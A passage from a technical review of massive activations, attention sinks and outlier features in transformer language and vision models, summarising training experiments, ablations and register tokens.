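| β₂ of 0.9 instead of 0.95 | 10.1 | 49.0% | 2,832 |
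| β₂ of 0.999 | 10.7 | 20.9% | 1,855 |
| 200 billion tokens | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| Loss only on positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |
| Loss only on positions 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% | 7,193 |

A model with more sinks is not always better trained. Sun and colleagues treat the share of heads with a sink as a sign of healthy optimization, and most of the table fits, but the run that never lowered its learning rate had more sinks than the baseline and worse perplexity. In Gu and colleagues' small models, raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the share from 18% to 41%, while the loss worsened from 3.73 to 3.80.

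The size of the largest activation does not track perplexity or the share of sinks. It more than tripled without weight decay, although sinks became rarer, and it halved when training used twice as much text, which made sinks more common. The last two rows are for models trained to predict only tokens with at least 1,024 or 2,048 tokens of preceding text. Sinks became much rarer in both, but the largest activation in the model with the 1,024-token minimum was ten times the baseline. Sun and colleagues take the drop in sinks as evidence that most sinks arise from learning to predict after short contexts.

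### Weight decay limits the spikes

Experiments in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, October 2026) show that weight decay stops the activation's growth, although the phrase "weight-decay-driven growth" in the subtitle seems to suggest the opposite. The researchers trained models of 51 to 380 million weights and also analysed saved checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open models.

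When training continued from a checkpoint near the peak of the largest activation, the median activation at the sink token kept rising without weight decay. With weight decay, the median fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate also declined. In a separate series of runs, stronger weight decay made the largest activation peak earlier and lower, and there was no peak without weight decay.

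They explain the peak as a balance between two forces. Let $w$ be the weights that write to the dimension with the largest activation, $u$ the gradient after Adam's rescaling, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. Each step of AdamW changes the weights by

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(u + \lambda w).$$

For small steps, the squared length of $w$ changes by about $-2\eta\,(w\cdot u + \lambda\lVert w\rVert^2)$. The weights therefore grow as long as

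$$G = \frac{-\,w\cdot u}{\lVert w\rVert^2} > \lambda,$$

and stop growing when $G$ has fallen to $\lambda$. In the experiments the height of the peak was roughly proportional to $\lambda^{-1/2}$, so four times as much weight decay halves it. McClendon and colleagues fitted this exponent to their runs and did not derive it from the theory.

The two studies agree on the direction of the effect. Adam's updates make the activations grow and weight decay limits that growth, so removing weight decay should produce larger spikes, as it did in the 7B model. A rise followed by a decline would also fit the smaller spike that Sun and colleagues found after 200 billion tokens, but two final values are not enough to show how the spikes changed during training.

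The balance does not explain the decline after the peak. In the 51M model, the length of $w$ rose from 10.8 to 11.5 while the activation fell, for reasons that remain unknown. That activation peaked at about 45, below the threshold of 100 for a massive activation, so the 7B experiment is more direct evidence about massive activations.

Moderate weight decay has the opposite effect on sinks, making them more common. Adding it to the 7B model raised the share of heads with a sink from 34% to 46%. In Gu and colleagues' models, the share rose from 15% without weight decay to 41% at 0.5, then fell to 6% at 2.0, where the models' predictions were also much worse.

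### Adam treats each coordinate separately

McClendon and colleagues also measured the force, $G$, that sustains the large dimensions in Pythia. With raw gradients, $G$ was around 0.0001, far below the weight decay of 0.01. It exceeded the weight decay only after Adam rescaled the gradients.

For every weight, Adam keeps a running average $m$ of its gradient and a running average $v$ of its squared gradient, and moves the weight in proportion to

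$$\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A weight with a steady gradient of 0.0001 has $m = 0.0001$ and $\sqrt v = 0.0001$, so it moves about as far as a weight with a steady gradient of 1. Small but persistent gradients can therefore build up large weights.

Adam's rescaling also gives individual dimensions a special status. Apart from the learned gains in normalization, a transformer would work equally well if one rotated the residual stream and adjusted the weights to match. A suitable rotation could turn a value of 1,000 in one of 4,096 dimensions into a value of about 16 in every dimension. Plain gradient descent preserves this symmetry, but Adam breaks it by rescaling each weight's update separately. McClendon and colleagues credit Elhage, Lasenby and Olah with tracing the alignment of large values with individual dimensions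 to Adam in 2023, after ruling out LayerNorm (a relative of RMSNorm) and rounding errors.

Kaul and colleagues tested the explanation on GPT-2 models with 130 million weights. They measured outliers by kurtosis, which is about 3 for values on a bell curve and much higher when a few values dominate. Training with Adam gave a kurtosis of 140, and RMSProp, which also rescales the update to each weight, gave 70. Plain gradient descent gave 3.2, or 5.0 with momentum, although these runs lasted eight times as long. The researchers then built OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients with a fixed random matrix, applies Adam's rescaling and rotates the result back. OrthoAdam gave a kurtosis of 3.0 with nearly the same perplexity as Adam.

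All these models also used softmax-1, which adds 1 to the softmax denominator so that a head's weights can sum to less than one. Kaul and colleagues got a less simple result when they varied the optimizer and the attention function separately in longer training runs. The table gives the average kurtosis for the first token and for all others.

| Optimizer and attention | GPT-2, first token | GPT-2, other tokens | Llama-style, first token | Llama-style, other tokens |
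|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, softmax | 515 | 142 | 435 | 170 |
| Adam, softmax-1 | 175 | 144 | 208 | 181 |
| OrthoAdam, softmax | 446 | 20 | 436 | 170 |
| OrthoAdam, softmax-1 | 10 | 7 | 4 | 7 |

In GPT-2, OrthoAdam removes most of the outliers from ordinary tokens, where outlier features occur, but few from the first token, where massive activations occur. Softmax-1 does the reverse. In the Llama-style model, however, OrthoAdam has no effect unless softmax-1 is also present. Normalization matters too. All the models in the table use a single learned gain for the whole vector, and in a shorter GPT-2 run with one gain per dimension, kurtosis was 381 despite OrthoAdam and softmax-1. Kaul and colleagues' results show that changing the optimizer is often not enough to remove outliers, although they call optimizers such as Adam the primary contributor.

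He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, likewise found fewer outliers with optimizers that do not rescale each weight separately. They also trained models with AdamW but without normalization layers, making other changes to keep training stable. In a model with 1.2 billion weights, kurtosis then stayed below about 20 and was at times roughly 10,000 times lower than in the standard design. Adam therefore does not produce strong outliers in every architecture. Outliers also don't seem to require learned gains, since a normalization method without them produced the highest kurtosis of the methods compared.

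Which dimensions become large depends on chance. McClendon and colleagues compared three Pythia models with 410 million weights that differed only in their random seed, and the three largest dimensions at the sink token were different in each. In one of the models, the final top three were already the largest by about step 4,000 of 143,000.

### Model size and token frequency

Dettmers and colleagues had found that outlier features spread to most tokens at around 6.7 billion weights, which suggested that size itself produces them. In *Intriguing Properties of Quantization at Scale*, Ahmadian, Dash and colleagues (2023) tested this by training models of the same design, each with 6 billion weights, under different settings. They then converted each model to 8-bit numbers and measured how much accuracy it lost. Accuracy fell by 1.36% with a weight decay of 0.001, but by only 0.09% with a weight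 decay of 0.1. Limiting the size of gradients also reduced the loss. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, increased it, as did training in fp16 rather than bf16, a 16-bit number format with a wider range.

With the best settings, a model with 52 billion weights lost less than 0.3% of its accuracy when quantized. OPT-66B, an open model from Meta, had lost about 42% on three of the same tests. Size alone therefore does not make a model fragile under quantization. The evidence about outlier features is less direct. None of the models Ahmadian and colleagues compared had a dimension that met the threshold of 6.0 used by Dettmers and colleagues, and adjusted counts of outlier dimensions did not clearly track the loss of accuracy.

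The training text may also contribute. In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (2022), Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues studied BERT, a 2018 Google model that predicts missing words from the text on both sides. Values in its outlier dimensions were larger for tokens common in the training text. To test whether frequency was a cause, they trained three smaller BERT models on altered text. They then measured each one's accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, before and after disabling its most damaging outlier dimension.

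| Training text | Full model | Outlier disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Separator token after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
| Separator only after every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| Separator after every sentence, many common words replaced by rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

Replacing common words nearly removed the dependence on outliers, as the frequency explanation predicts. But that model was also worse to begin with, and Puccetti and colleagues concede that this could account for part of the change. The model in the second row had about a tenth as many separators, one of the most common tokens, yet its outlier mattered more, which is harder to reconcile with the explanation. They suggest that this model relied more on the outlier dimension because it had only one harmful outlier. Frequency probably contributes, but "driven by" in the paper's title is too strong a claim to base on these three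 models.

### Gradients gather at the sink

Normalization hides the size of a spike from the next block, so the model's predictions do little to explain such extreme values. In *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, Chen, Lin and Yao (2026) look for an explanation in the backward pass, the stage of training that computes gradients from the last layer to the first.

Attention weights route gradients as well as values. If $g_i$ is the gradient at a head's output for token $i$, the gradient at the value vector of token $j$ is

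$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_j} = \sum_{i \ge j} \alpha_{ij}\, g_i.$$

Suppose 2,000 tokens each give 80% of their attention to the first token, and their gradients have equal length. The first token's value then receives 1,600 times the gradient of a single token if the gradients point the same way, and about 36 times if they point in random directions. Chen and colleagues call this concentration a gradient sink. In six models, the typical gradient at the first token's normalized input was 10 to 100 times the average for the next 31 tokens.

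Apart from the learned gains, RMSNorm divides the gradients passing back to the residual stream by at least the token's root mean square, which is its vector's length divided by $\sqrt d$. In the earlier example, the spike therefore shrinks the gradient by a factor of about 235, the same factor by which it shrinks the ordinary entries. Chen and colleagues think massive activations protect the residual stream from the gradients that concentrate at the sink.

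If so, weakening those gradients by other means should shrink the spikes but leave the sinks. Chen and colleagues multiplied each value vector $v$ by $\lVert v\rVert^2/(\lVert v\rVert^2+C)$, where $C$ is a positive scale. Sink tokens have short value vectors, so this weakens their gradients most. In models with 300 million weights, the typical gradient ratio at the first token fell from 40 to 5.6. That token's activations shrank markedly, but the sinks remained. The same happened in a control that changed only the gradients, so the altered values were probably not responsible.

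The control shows that gradients at the sink affect the size of the spikes, but not that the spikes grow because they damp gradients. Training lowers the prediction loss and does not directly favor smaller gradients. Large gradients might simply cause larger updates to the weights that write the spike, in which case weaker gradients would also produce smaller spikes. The 7B results also fit the damping explanation poorly, because the model trained only on later positions had far fewer sinks but a spike ten times larger. However, the share of heads with a sink is only a rough guide to the gradients, and nobody has measured the gradients in that model.

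McClendon and colleagues confirmed the damping by removing large dimensions one at a time. As they did, the gradient at the sink token changed in inverse proportion to the token's root mean square. The damping explains why a spike might need a minimum size, but it doesn't explain why the spike peaks and declines.

### How far "artifact" is justified

Sun and colleagues call spikes an "artifact" of the pre-norm design, which normalizes the input to each block but not the running sum, and call sinks a "learned workaround". If we judge by origin, "artifact" best describes the choice of dimension, which changes with the random seed. It also describes much of the size of massive activations, because predictions were no better with the spike of 12,275 than with the one of 3,818. Outlier features are a mixed case, because they depend on the optimizer, the normalization step and perhaps the training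 text. The word describes sinks least well, because they appear as a model learns to predict, in positions that suit the data and the loss, and Ran-Milo proved that at least one task requires them under softmax.

Deleting a feature that arose by accident can still damage a model. Puccetti and colleagues took a BERT model with 110 million parameters that had been fine-tuned (trained further on a particular task) and set the 48 parameters of two outlier dimensions to zero. Accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 58.4%, while zeroing two random dimensions changed nothing. They also cite a 2021 study by Kovaleva and colleagues in which models recovered fully when the outliers were removed before fine-tuning, so further training could make up for the loss.

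## What these features do in a trained model

The most direct evidence that trained models depend on massive activations comes from deleting them. Sun and colleagues (2024) ran LLaMA2-7B up to layer 2, where its massive activations first appear, set those few values to zero, then ran the remaining layers. Perplexity overflowed to infinity on all three text collections they used. The average score on five tests of reading and everyday reasoning fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Guessing would score about 40%, because three of the tests offer two answers and the other two usually offer four. Replacing the same values with their averages over 100 texts changed almost nothing. The table gives perplexity on one collection, WikiText.

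| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

### The values act as a constant

Replacing the values with their averages, which carry no information about the current text, did not change the predictions. The model therefore depends on the values being large, but not on how they vary. They vary little anyway. In LLaMA2-13B, the standard deviation of the largest value is about 1% of its mean.

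This conclusion applies to the values of the massive activations, not to everything about the tokens that carry them. Sun and colleagues did not change the other 4,094 entries in each spike token's vector. They also kept the massive activations in their original positions, so in LLaMA2-7B one pair of averages was still on the first full stop or newline, whose position depends on the text.

Inside attention, the constant values lead to a nearly constant output. Sun and colleagues split what attention passes to token $k$ into a part from the sink tokens, $C$, and a part from all the others:

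$$\sum_{j} \alpha_{kj} v_j = \sum_{j\in C}\alpha_{kj}v_j + \sum_{j\notin C}\alpha_{kj}v_j.$$

For the text "Summer is warm. Winter is cold.", $C$ contains "Summer" and the first full stop. The first sum was nearly the same for every token and was similar in other texts. It works like a bias term in attention, although the architecture has no such term.

### Deletion is nearly harmless in some models

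Not all models collapse as LLaMA2-7B did. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated both ablations on 18 open models, 17 of which had massive activations. Replacing the values with their means did almost no harm in any of them. Setting the values to zero had effects ranging from none to total failure, as these WikiText perplexities show.

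| Model | Unchanged | Massive activations set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.99 | 26,200,000 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| OLMo-7B | 7.14 | 15,550 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 6.88 | 172 |
| Falcon-7B | 10.89 | 110 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 5.49 | 5.52 |
| OPT-6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |

Even models from one family differ in how much they depend on massive activations. Among the three versions of Gemma 3, an open model from Google, only the middle size fails badly without them. This dependence therefore needs to be tested in each model.

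Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict the outcome, but they noticed a weak pattern. Deletion tends to do the most harm in models where the spike appears abruptly, stays level and disappears abruptly, as in LLaMA2-7B. It did little harm in Falcon-2-11B, where the spike grows in several steps. This may be because the researchers deleted the values only once, in the layer where they first appear. If later layers add to the spike, they may restore much of what the deletion removed. In that case, a small effect in this test shows only that the model can recover from one deletion, not that it could work without the spike.

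### Sinks let a head add almost nothing

A sink with a short value vector gives a head somewhere to put its spare attention without adding much to the token. If a head gives the sink a weight of $\alpha$ and the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's output is about

$$(1-\alpha)\,\bar v,$$

where $\bar v$ is the weighted average of the other tokens' values. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the head passes on half of that average, and with $\alpha = 0.99$ only a hundredth. Researchers call the second case a "no-op", programmers' shorthand for an instruction that does nothing. Gu and colleagues found that the first token does have much shorter value vectors than other tokens, even though its vector in the residual stream is far longer.

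One head in the first layer of Gemma 7B shows the mechanism. Barbero and colleagues describe the head as an if-else statement. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the beginning-of-sequence token. In their example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and the beginning-of-sequence token has the shortest, so the head makes a large change after an apostrophe and almost none elsewhere.

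Heads with more general functions behave the same way. In *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning*, Li (2026) examined induction heads, which continue a repeated passage by looking up what came next the first time. On ordinary text, three such heads in GPT-2 gave 79% to 97% of their attention to the first token. When Li gave the models a random sequence followed by an exact copy, induction heads moved 84% to 93% of their attention to the matching places in the first copy.

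The same pattern occurs in BERT, where tokens can also attend to later tokens. Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, found a head that often gives nearly all its attention to separator tokens, full stops and commas, whose value vectors are small. On other inputs the head gives part of its attention to ordinary tokens, so it updates some tokens and leaves the rest nearly unchanged. They also found heads in an image transformer that attend this way to uninformative background patches.

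Bondarenko and colleagues also use the no-op to explain why outliers become so large. Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. If a sink competes with 1,000 other tokens that have equal scores, its score must be 11.5 higher than theirs to leave them 1% of the attention in total, and 13.8 higher to leave them 0.1%. Normalization shrinks large entries before attention computes its scores, so an earlier feed-forward block has to write very large values to keep such a gap. Because a wider gap always brings the other tokens' weights closer to zero, Bondarenko and colleagues expect outliers to keep growing as training continues. That prediction is doubtful for massive activations, since the largest one was smaller after longer training in the 7B runs described earlier.

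The no-op and the constant bias differ slightly in function. A short value vector with a weight near one still adds a small fixed vector to every token, which the model could use. But when Gu and colleagues gave heads an extra key whose value was exactly zero, most sinks moved to that key. Heads evidently don't need the constant, at least when the extra key is present from the start of training.

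### Sinks may limit mixing between tokens

Each attention layer adds averages of other tokens' information to a token's vector, and repeating this makes the vectors more alike. In a network with only attention layers, and without residual connections or nonlinear steps, the differences between tokens shrink exponentially with depth, which is called rank collapse. Barbero and colleagues argue that deep models risk a milder form of this "over-mixing" and that sinks reduce it, because attention to the first token does not mix the others together.

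They measure mixing by how strongly a small change to token $i$ at the input affects token $j$ after $L$ layers. If $h^{(\ell)}$ is a token's vector after layer $\ell$, they prove that

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial h_j^{(L)}}{\partial h_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le K^L \sum_{\text{paths } i \to j}\; \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \bar\alpha^{(\ell)}.$$

A path passes through one token per layer on its way from $i$ to $j$. The factor $\bar\alpha^{(\ell)}$ is the attention along one step, summed over heads, plus a fixed amount if the path stays on the same token. The constant $K$ bounds how much any layer can amplify a change. Suppose a sink takes 80% of the attention in every head, and the other tokens share the remaining 20% in the same proportions as before. A path that moves between ordinary tokens three times then contributes $0.2^3$, or 0.8%, of what it would without the sink. The formula gives only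 an upper limit, and its derivation treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token also changes them.

To test the idea, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a text, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect through Gemma 7B. When the researchers left out the beginning-of-sequence token, the change spread much further through the other tokens and attention became more evenly distributed. This fits the account, but Owen and colleagues found that leaving out the token also removes the massive activations from Gemma 7B and makes predictions worse in every Gemma model they tested. The wider spread could therefore result from this damage as well as from the loss of what sinks normally do.

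The account predicts stronger sinks in larger models and in models trained on longer texts, because both give information more opportunities to mix. Barbero and colleagues report support for both predictions, and about 80% of the heads in the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 have strong sinks. They also call sinks necessary for learning from long contexts. The 2026 training runs by Sun and colleagues count against that claim. Their 7B model that learned to predict only tokens with at least 1,024 tokens before them had far fewer sinks than the baseline but the same perplexity. If sinks were mainly a defense against mixing in long contexts, that model should have needed them at least as much as the baseline did.

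To describe the effect on mixing in another way, Li takes each head's table of attention weights, subtracts a table in which every token attends only to the first, and calculates how much the remainder could amplify differences between tokens if the model applied it repeatedly. In 86% of the heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-410m, and nearly all in Llama-3-8B, this amplification was significantly lower than when Li shuffled each token's attention weights among the positions it could attend to. Li therefore calls sinks "transient dampers". The comparison confirms that sinks suppress exchange between tokens, but not that the model benefits. A head that always attends to the first token leaves almost no remainder, so its amplification is low almost by definition.

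### Some tasks require a sink under softmax

Ran-Milo's theorem proves the no-op account for the task described earlier. In that task, a model must output an average at a trigger token and zero everywhere else, much as the apostrophe head responds only to apostrophes. The first token has no content and does not count towards the average, while the other tokens have random content.

The proof works by contradiction. Let $V$ be the matrix that turns a token's vector into its contribution to the output. Suppose that at some position where the output should be zero, a nearly perfect model gives a substantial share of its attention to an ordinary token $x$. The contribution $Vx$ must then be nearly zero. Ran-Milo uses shorter texts to rule out several contributions cancelling each other. Because the content is random, the same must hold for a range of tokens, including two tokens $z$ and $z'$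 that differ in only one coordinate.

Replacing $z'$ with $z$ between the first token and a trigger changes the correct average by $\tfrac12(z-z')$. But $Vz$ and $Vz'$ are both nearly zero, so neither can produce this change. The trigger's own contribution is always a multiple of one fixed vector, so it cannot account for differences in every coordinate. The model would therefore fail at the trigger. To succeed, it must put its spare attention on the first token, whose value can be zero because it has no content to preserve.

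The proof applies to softmax and to any other attention function whose weights always sum to at least some fixed positive amount and in which an added token never raises the weight of an existing one. For models with several attention layers, Ran-Milo proves the weaker result that at least one layer must have a sink, at one or more of the positions where the output should be zero. In an experiment with four layers of four heads, one head gave the first token almost no attention while others had strong sinks. The theorem therefore does not rule out removing the sink from an individual head.

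The theorem also doesn't cover massive activations. The first token in this task carries a marker of ordinary size, and the proof requires only that the attention weights concentrate on that token. The theorem doesn't show how many heads in a language model perform such a task. A small unwanted output may be acceptable in a real head, whereas the theorem requires that output to be almost exactly zero.

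### Removing outlier features from BERT

Researchers found that models depend on outlier dimensions before anyone had named massive activations. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) studied BERT and its relatives, which end each layer with LayerNorm, a step that applies a learned gain and bias to each dimension. They looked for dimensions in which both parameters were unusually far from the average in many layers, and found only a few per model. They then removed these dimensions from every layer's output by setting both parameters to zero.

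The table shows the loss on predicting missing words. Disabling one dimension in RoBERTa, a BERT model with a revised training procedure, changes only 24 parameters.

| Model | Full model | One ordinary dimension disabled | Most damaging outlier disabled | All outliers disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2.26 | 2.26 | 2.44 | 2.93 |
| BERT-base | 2.30 | 2.31 | 3.33 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 2.28 | 2.29 | 3.22 | 5.49 |
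| RoBERTa | 1.99 | 2.03 | 5.23 | 7.85 |

With its outlier dimensions disabled, RoBERTa filled the blank in a list of film genres, "comedy, [blank], and horror", with "dinner". Disabling the same number of ordinary dimensions left the loss near its original value.

The size of the parameters explains only part of the damage. Kovaleva and colleagues also disabled the largest biases in BERT-base, wherever they occurred, and the matching gains, 48 parameters in all. The loss rose to 3.42, compared with 4.53 when they disabled the same number in the two outlier dimensions. The damage also depends on the same dimension being unusual in layer after layer.

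When Puccetti and colleagues disabled both outliers in BERT-base models that had already been fine-tuned for particular tasks, the models lost between 8.6 and 44.1 points. When the researchers disabled the outliers before fine-tuning, the losses were only 0.7 to 2.9 points, so recovery was nearly complete.

These experiments show that the model depends on these dimensions, but not what the dimensions do. Setting a gain and a bias to zero removes both the constant part of a dimension and any information in its variation. Kovaleva and colleagues did not try fixing the dimension at its mean instead, which would have kept the constant part. BERT's outliers are also hard to classify as either outlier features or massive activations. Kovaleva and colleagues found abnormally large values in these dimensions for up to 95% of tokens, as one would expect of outlier features. Bondarenko and colleagues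 counted only values more than six standard deviations from the mean, and over 97% of those occurred at separators, full stops and commas.

### Outlier features may control the size of everything else

According to Qiu and colleagues, outlier features matter because one very large entry in a vector makes RMSNorm shrink all the others. A model could therefore use an outlier to control the scale of the other entries, just as a sink's share of attention controls how much a head passes on from other tokens.

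For this to work, the outlier itself should not dominate what the next block receives. Qiu and colleagues found that the learned gain for such a dimension is tiny, for example 0.006 when most gains are near 1. If $r$ is the outlier's share of the vector's length, $g$ the largest gain and $\epsilon g$ the outlier's gain, they show that the typical size of an entry after normalization is at most

$$g\sqrt{(1-r^2)+\epsilon^2r^2}.$$

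With $\epsilon = 0.006$, this limit is $0.87g$ for $r = 0.5$, $0.44g$ for $r = 0.9$ and $0.14g$ for $r = 0.99$. A model can make the outlier larger or smaller to set how strongly the next block receives everything else.

An outlier could still carry some information after a tiny gain shrinks it. In a vector of 2,048 dimensions, the size Qiu and colleagues used, an outlier with $r = 0.9$ has a normalized value of about 41. A gain of 0.006 reduces it to about 0.24, while the other entries have a typical size of 0.44. Removing the dimension does too much harm to be explained by the loss of one ordinary entry among 2,048, but the outlier's effect on all the other entries can explain it.

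If models need this control, preventing large values during training should worsen their performance. Qiu and colleagues trained models with 2 billion weights on 120 billion tokens and capped every value in the residual stream at a fixed maximum. They repeated some of the runs with a learned gate that can reduce a head's output directly, so the model has less need for sinks and massive activations. The table gives the final loss.

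| Cap on residual-stream values | Standard attention | Gated attention |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.964 | 1.957 |
| 1,000 | 1.970 | 1.958 |
| 100 | training diverged | not tested |
| 10 | training diverged | 1.960 |

The divergence at a cap of 100 is weak evidence about outlier features, because the standard model had values of up to 6,000 and the cap also removed its massive activations. With gates, training finished even with a cap of 10, which raised the loss by only 0.003. Qiu and colleagues conclude that disrupting attention causes most of the instability, and that outlier features contribute to performance on a smaller scale.

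They also replaced RMSNorm with Dynamic Tanh, a function that treats each entry separately, so that one large entry cannot shrink the rest. The largest activation fell to 73, and the loss rose from 1.964 to 2.216. This model trained stably only at about a ninth of the baseline's learning rate, and the lower rate may have contributed to the higher loss. Owen and colleagues made the same replacement in a Llama-style model with a billion weights, and performance fell much less. The largest activation fell from 1,416 to 47, while average accuracy on a set of language tasks went from 50.3% to 49.9%.

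The hypothesis explains the tiny gains and the harm from deletion better than the idea that outlier features store information. The word "essential" in the paper's subtitle is too strong, given that the cap with gates does little harm and given the results of Owen and colleagues. Qiu and colleagues also leave open why a model would need to rescale its vectors.

### Weakening the first token can help

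Weakening sinks and massive activations does not always do harm, even if they are useful. Shi and colleagues found this in Qwen3-4B after fine-tuning it to follow instructions. They thought that the first token's nearly constant direction made attention too rigid. From the layer where the spike forms onwards, they set some of the first token's entries to zero before attention used them, starting with the dimensions that have the largest RMSNorm gains. They left the rest of the model unchanged.

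| Share of the first token's entries set to zero | Average score on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 64.43 |
| 10% | 64.91 |
| 30% | 64.88 |
| 50% | 64.74 |
| 70% | 64.63 |
| 100% | 37.89 |

The improvement is at most half a point, which is less striking than how much the model tolerates before it collapses. Attention to the first token weakened but did not disappear. Shi and colleagues conclude that a moderately weakened sink works better than a full-strength sink or none.

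The order in which they removed entries suggests a different interpretation. In LLaMA2-7B, the dimensions with massive activations have very small gains. If the same is true of Qwen3-4B, the method removes those dimensions last, and even the 70% setting leaves them intact. The experiment would then show that most of the first token's ordinary entries are dispensable, as the constant-bias account predicts. In the same paper, performance dropped substantially when the researchers instead removed the dimensions with the largest activations, which points to this interpretation.

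The collapse also depends on the model's training and the task. In a version of Qwen3-4B fine-tuned on mathematics, removing all the entries lowered the score on Math500, a set of competition-style problems, from 43.0 to 38.3, but left the score on simpler word problems at about 20 to 21. When Shi and colleagues also removed all the entries during instruction fine-tuning, the average score was 62.24 instead of 37.89. As in BERT, the model could adapt to most of the loss if it was trained without the missing part.

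### Clamping the same dimensions affects models differently

Li tested whether massive activations sustain sinks. In each of three models, Li took the three dimensions with the largest values at the first token and held them at zero or at an ordinary value throughout the network. The table shows the prediction loss and the average share of attention on the beginning-of-sequence token.

| Model | Attention before | Attention after | Loss before | Loss after |
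|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 55% | 55% | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 71% | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 68% | 5% | 3.2 | 14.1 |

In Llama-3-8B, the sink almost disappeared, and the freed attention spread widely over other tokens. Tokens' attention to themselves and to their immediate predecessors hardly changed. The model's predictions became worse than a uniform guess among the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary, which would give a loss of 11.8. In GPT-2 and Pythia, the sinks remained, but the loss still rose sharply. Clamping three random dimensions instead raised the loss by at most 0.18.

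Li attributes the difference to architecture. Llama uses RMSNorm and applies rotary position encoding to whole queries and keys, while the other two models use LayerNorm. But the three models also differ in size and training data, so comparing them cannot isolate the cause, and Li used only eight texts. The GPT-2 result is consistent with the circuit described earlier, in which much of the sink remained after researchers removed the three large dimensions from the keys.

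The damage to GPT-2 and Pythia shows that these dimensions do more than sustain sinks. However, Li clamped them for every token, not only for spike tokens. This removed whole columns of the residual stream, including any outlier features or ordinary information that other tokens held there. Li also repeated the change throughout the network, so later layers could not restore the values. Either difference could explain why clamping ruined GPT-2, while a single deletion by Owen and colleagues changed its perplexity by at most half a percent.

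The Llama-3-8B result applies to the trained model, not to every model with a similar design. In the billion-parameter model that Owen and colleagues trained with Dynamic Tanh, no activation exceeded 47, yet attention still concentrated on a few tokens, though less strongly. A Llama-style model can therefore learn to form attention sinks without massive activations, but a model that has learned to form sinks through massive activations loses the sinks when an editor removes those activations.

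## Register tokens in vision models

In some vision models, an editor can move the function of an unplanned feature instead of deleting it. Darcet and colleagues found background patches with long vectors, whose function registers can take over, but their method requires training the model with registers from the start. In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) achieved much the same result in already trained models without further training. Researchers disagree about whether registers store information about the image or act as a constant.

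### Outlier patches and the tokens that replaced them

Along with its patches, an image transformer usually has a class token, whose final vector summarizes the whole image. Darcet and colleagues set out to explain why LOST, an algorithm that finds objects without labels by comparing patches, worked well with Meta's DINO model but poorly with its stronger successor, DINOv2.

In the largest DINOv2 model, most patch vectors had lengths below 100, but a separate group of outliers exceeded 150. The outliers emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after a third of training. They appeared in the three largest of six model sizes. The patches where they occurred closely resembled their neighbors. To find out what information the outliers contained, the researchers trained linear probes, which are simple models that predict one kind of information from a single token.

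| Information probed | Ordinary patch | Outlier patch | Class token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the image (accuracy) | 41.7% | 22.8% | not tested |
| The patch's own pixels (error) | 18.4 | 25.2 | not tested |
| ImageNet category (accuracy) | 65.8% | 69.0% | 86.0% |
| Type of aircraft (accuracy) | 17.1% | 79.1% | 87.3% |
| Type of car (accuracy) | 10.8% | 85.2% | 91.5% |

Outlier tokens hold less information about their own patch and more about the whole image. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models reuse the tokens of redundant patches to store, process and retrieve global information. The model loses local detail this way, so they gave it extra tokens, called registers, to use instead. They added the registers to the patch tokens at the input, kept them through every layer and discarded them at the end. Four registers increase computation by less than 2%.

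"Vision Transformers Need Registers" compares three kinds of model, each trained with and without registers. DeiT-III learns from labels, OpenCLIP from captions and DINOv2 from images alone. The table gives scores without registers and with four, where higher is better. Segmentation means assigning a category to every part of an image.

| Model | ImageNet | Segmentation | Object discovery with LOST |
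|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-III | 84.7 → 84.7 | 38.9 → 39.1 | 11.7 → 27.1 |
| OpenCLIP | 78.2 → 78.1 | 26.6 → 26.7 | 38.8 → 37.1 |
| DINOv2 | 84.3 → 84.8 | 46.6 → 47.9 | 35.3 → 55.4 |

With registers, the outlier patches disappeared from all three models, and the attention maps lost their bright spots in the background. A single register was enough to clear the maps in DINOv2. That register also held the information the outliers had held. A probe identified aircraft from it with 71.1% accuracy, compared with 73.3% from outlier patches in the model without a register. Ordinary patches changed little. OpenCLIP did not improve at object discovery, probably because the researchers ran LOST, the object-discovery method, on its value vectors, which showed no outliers even without registers.

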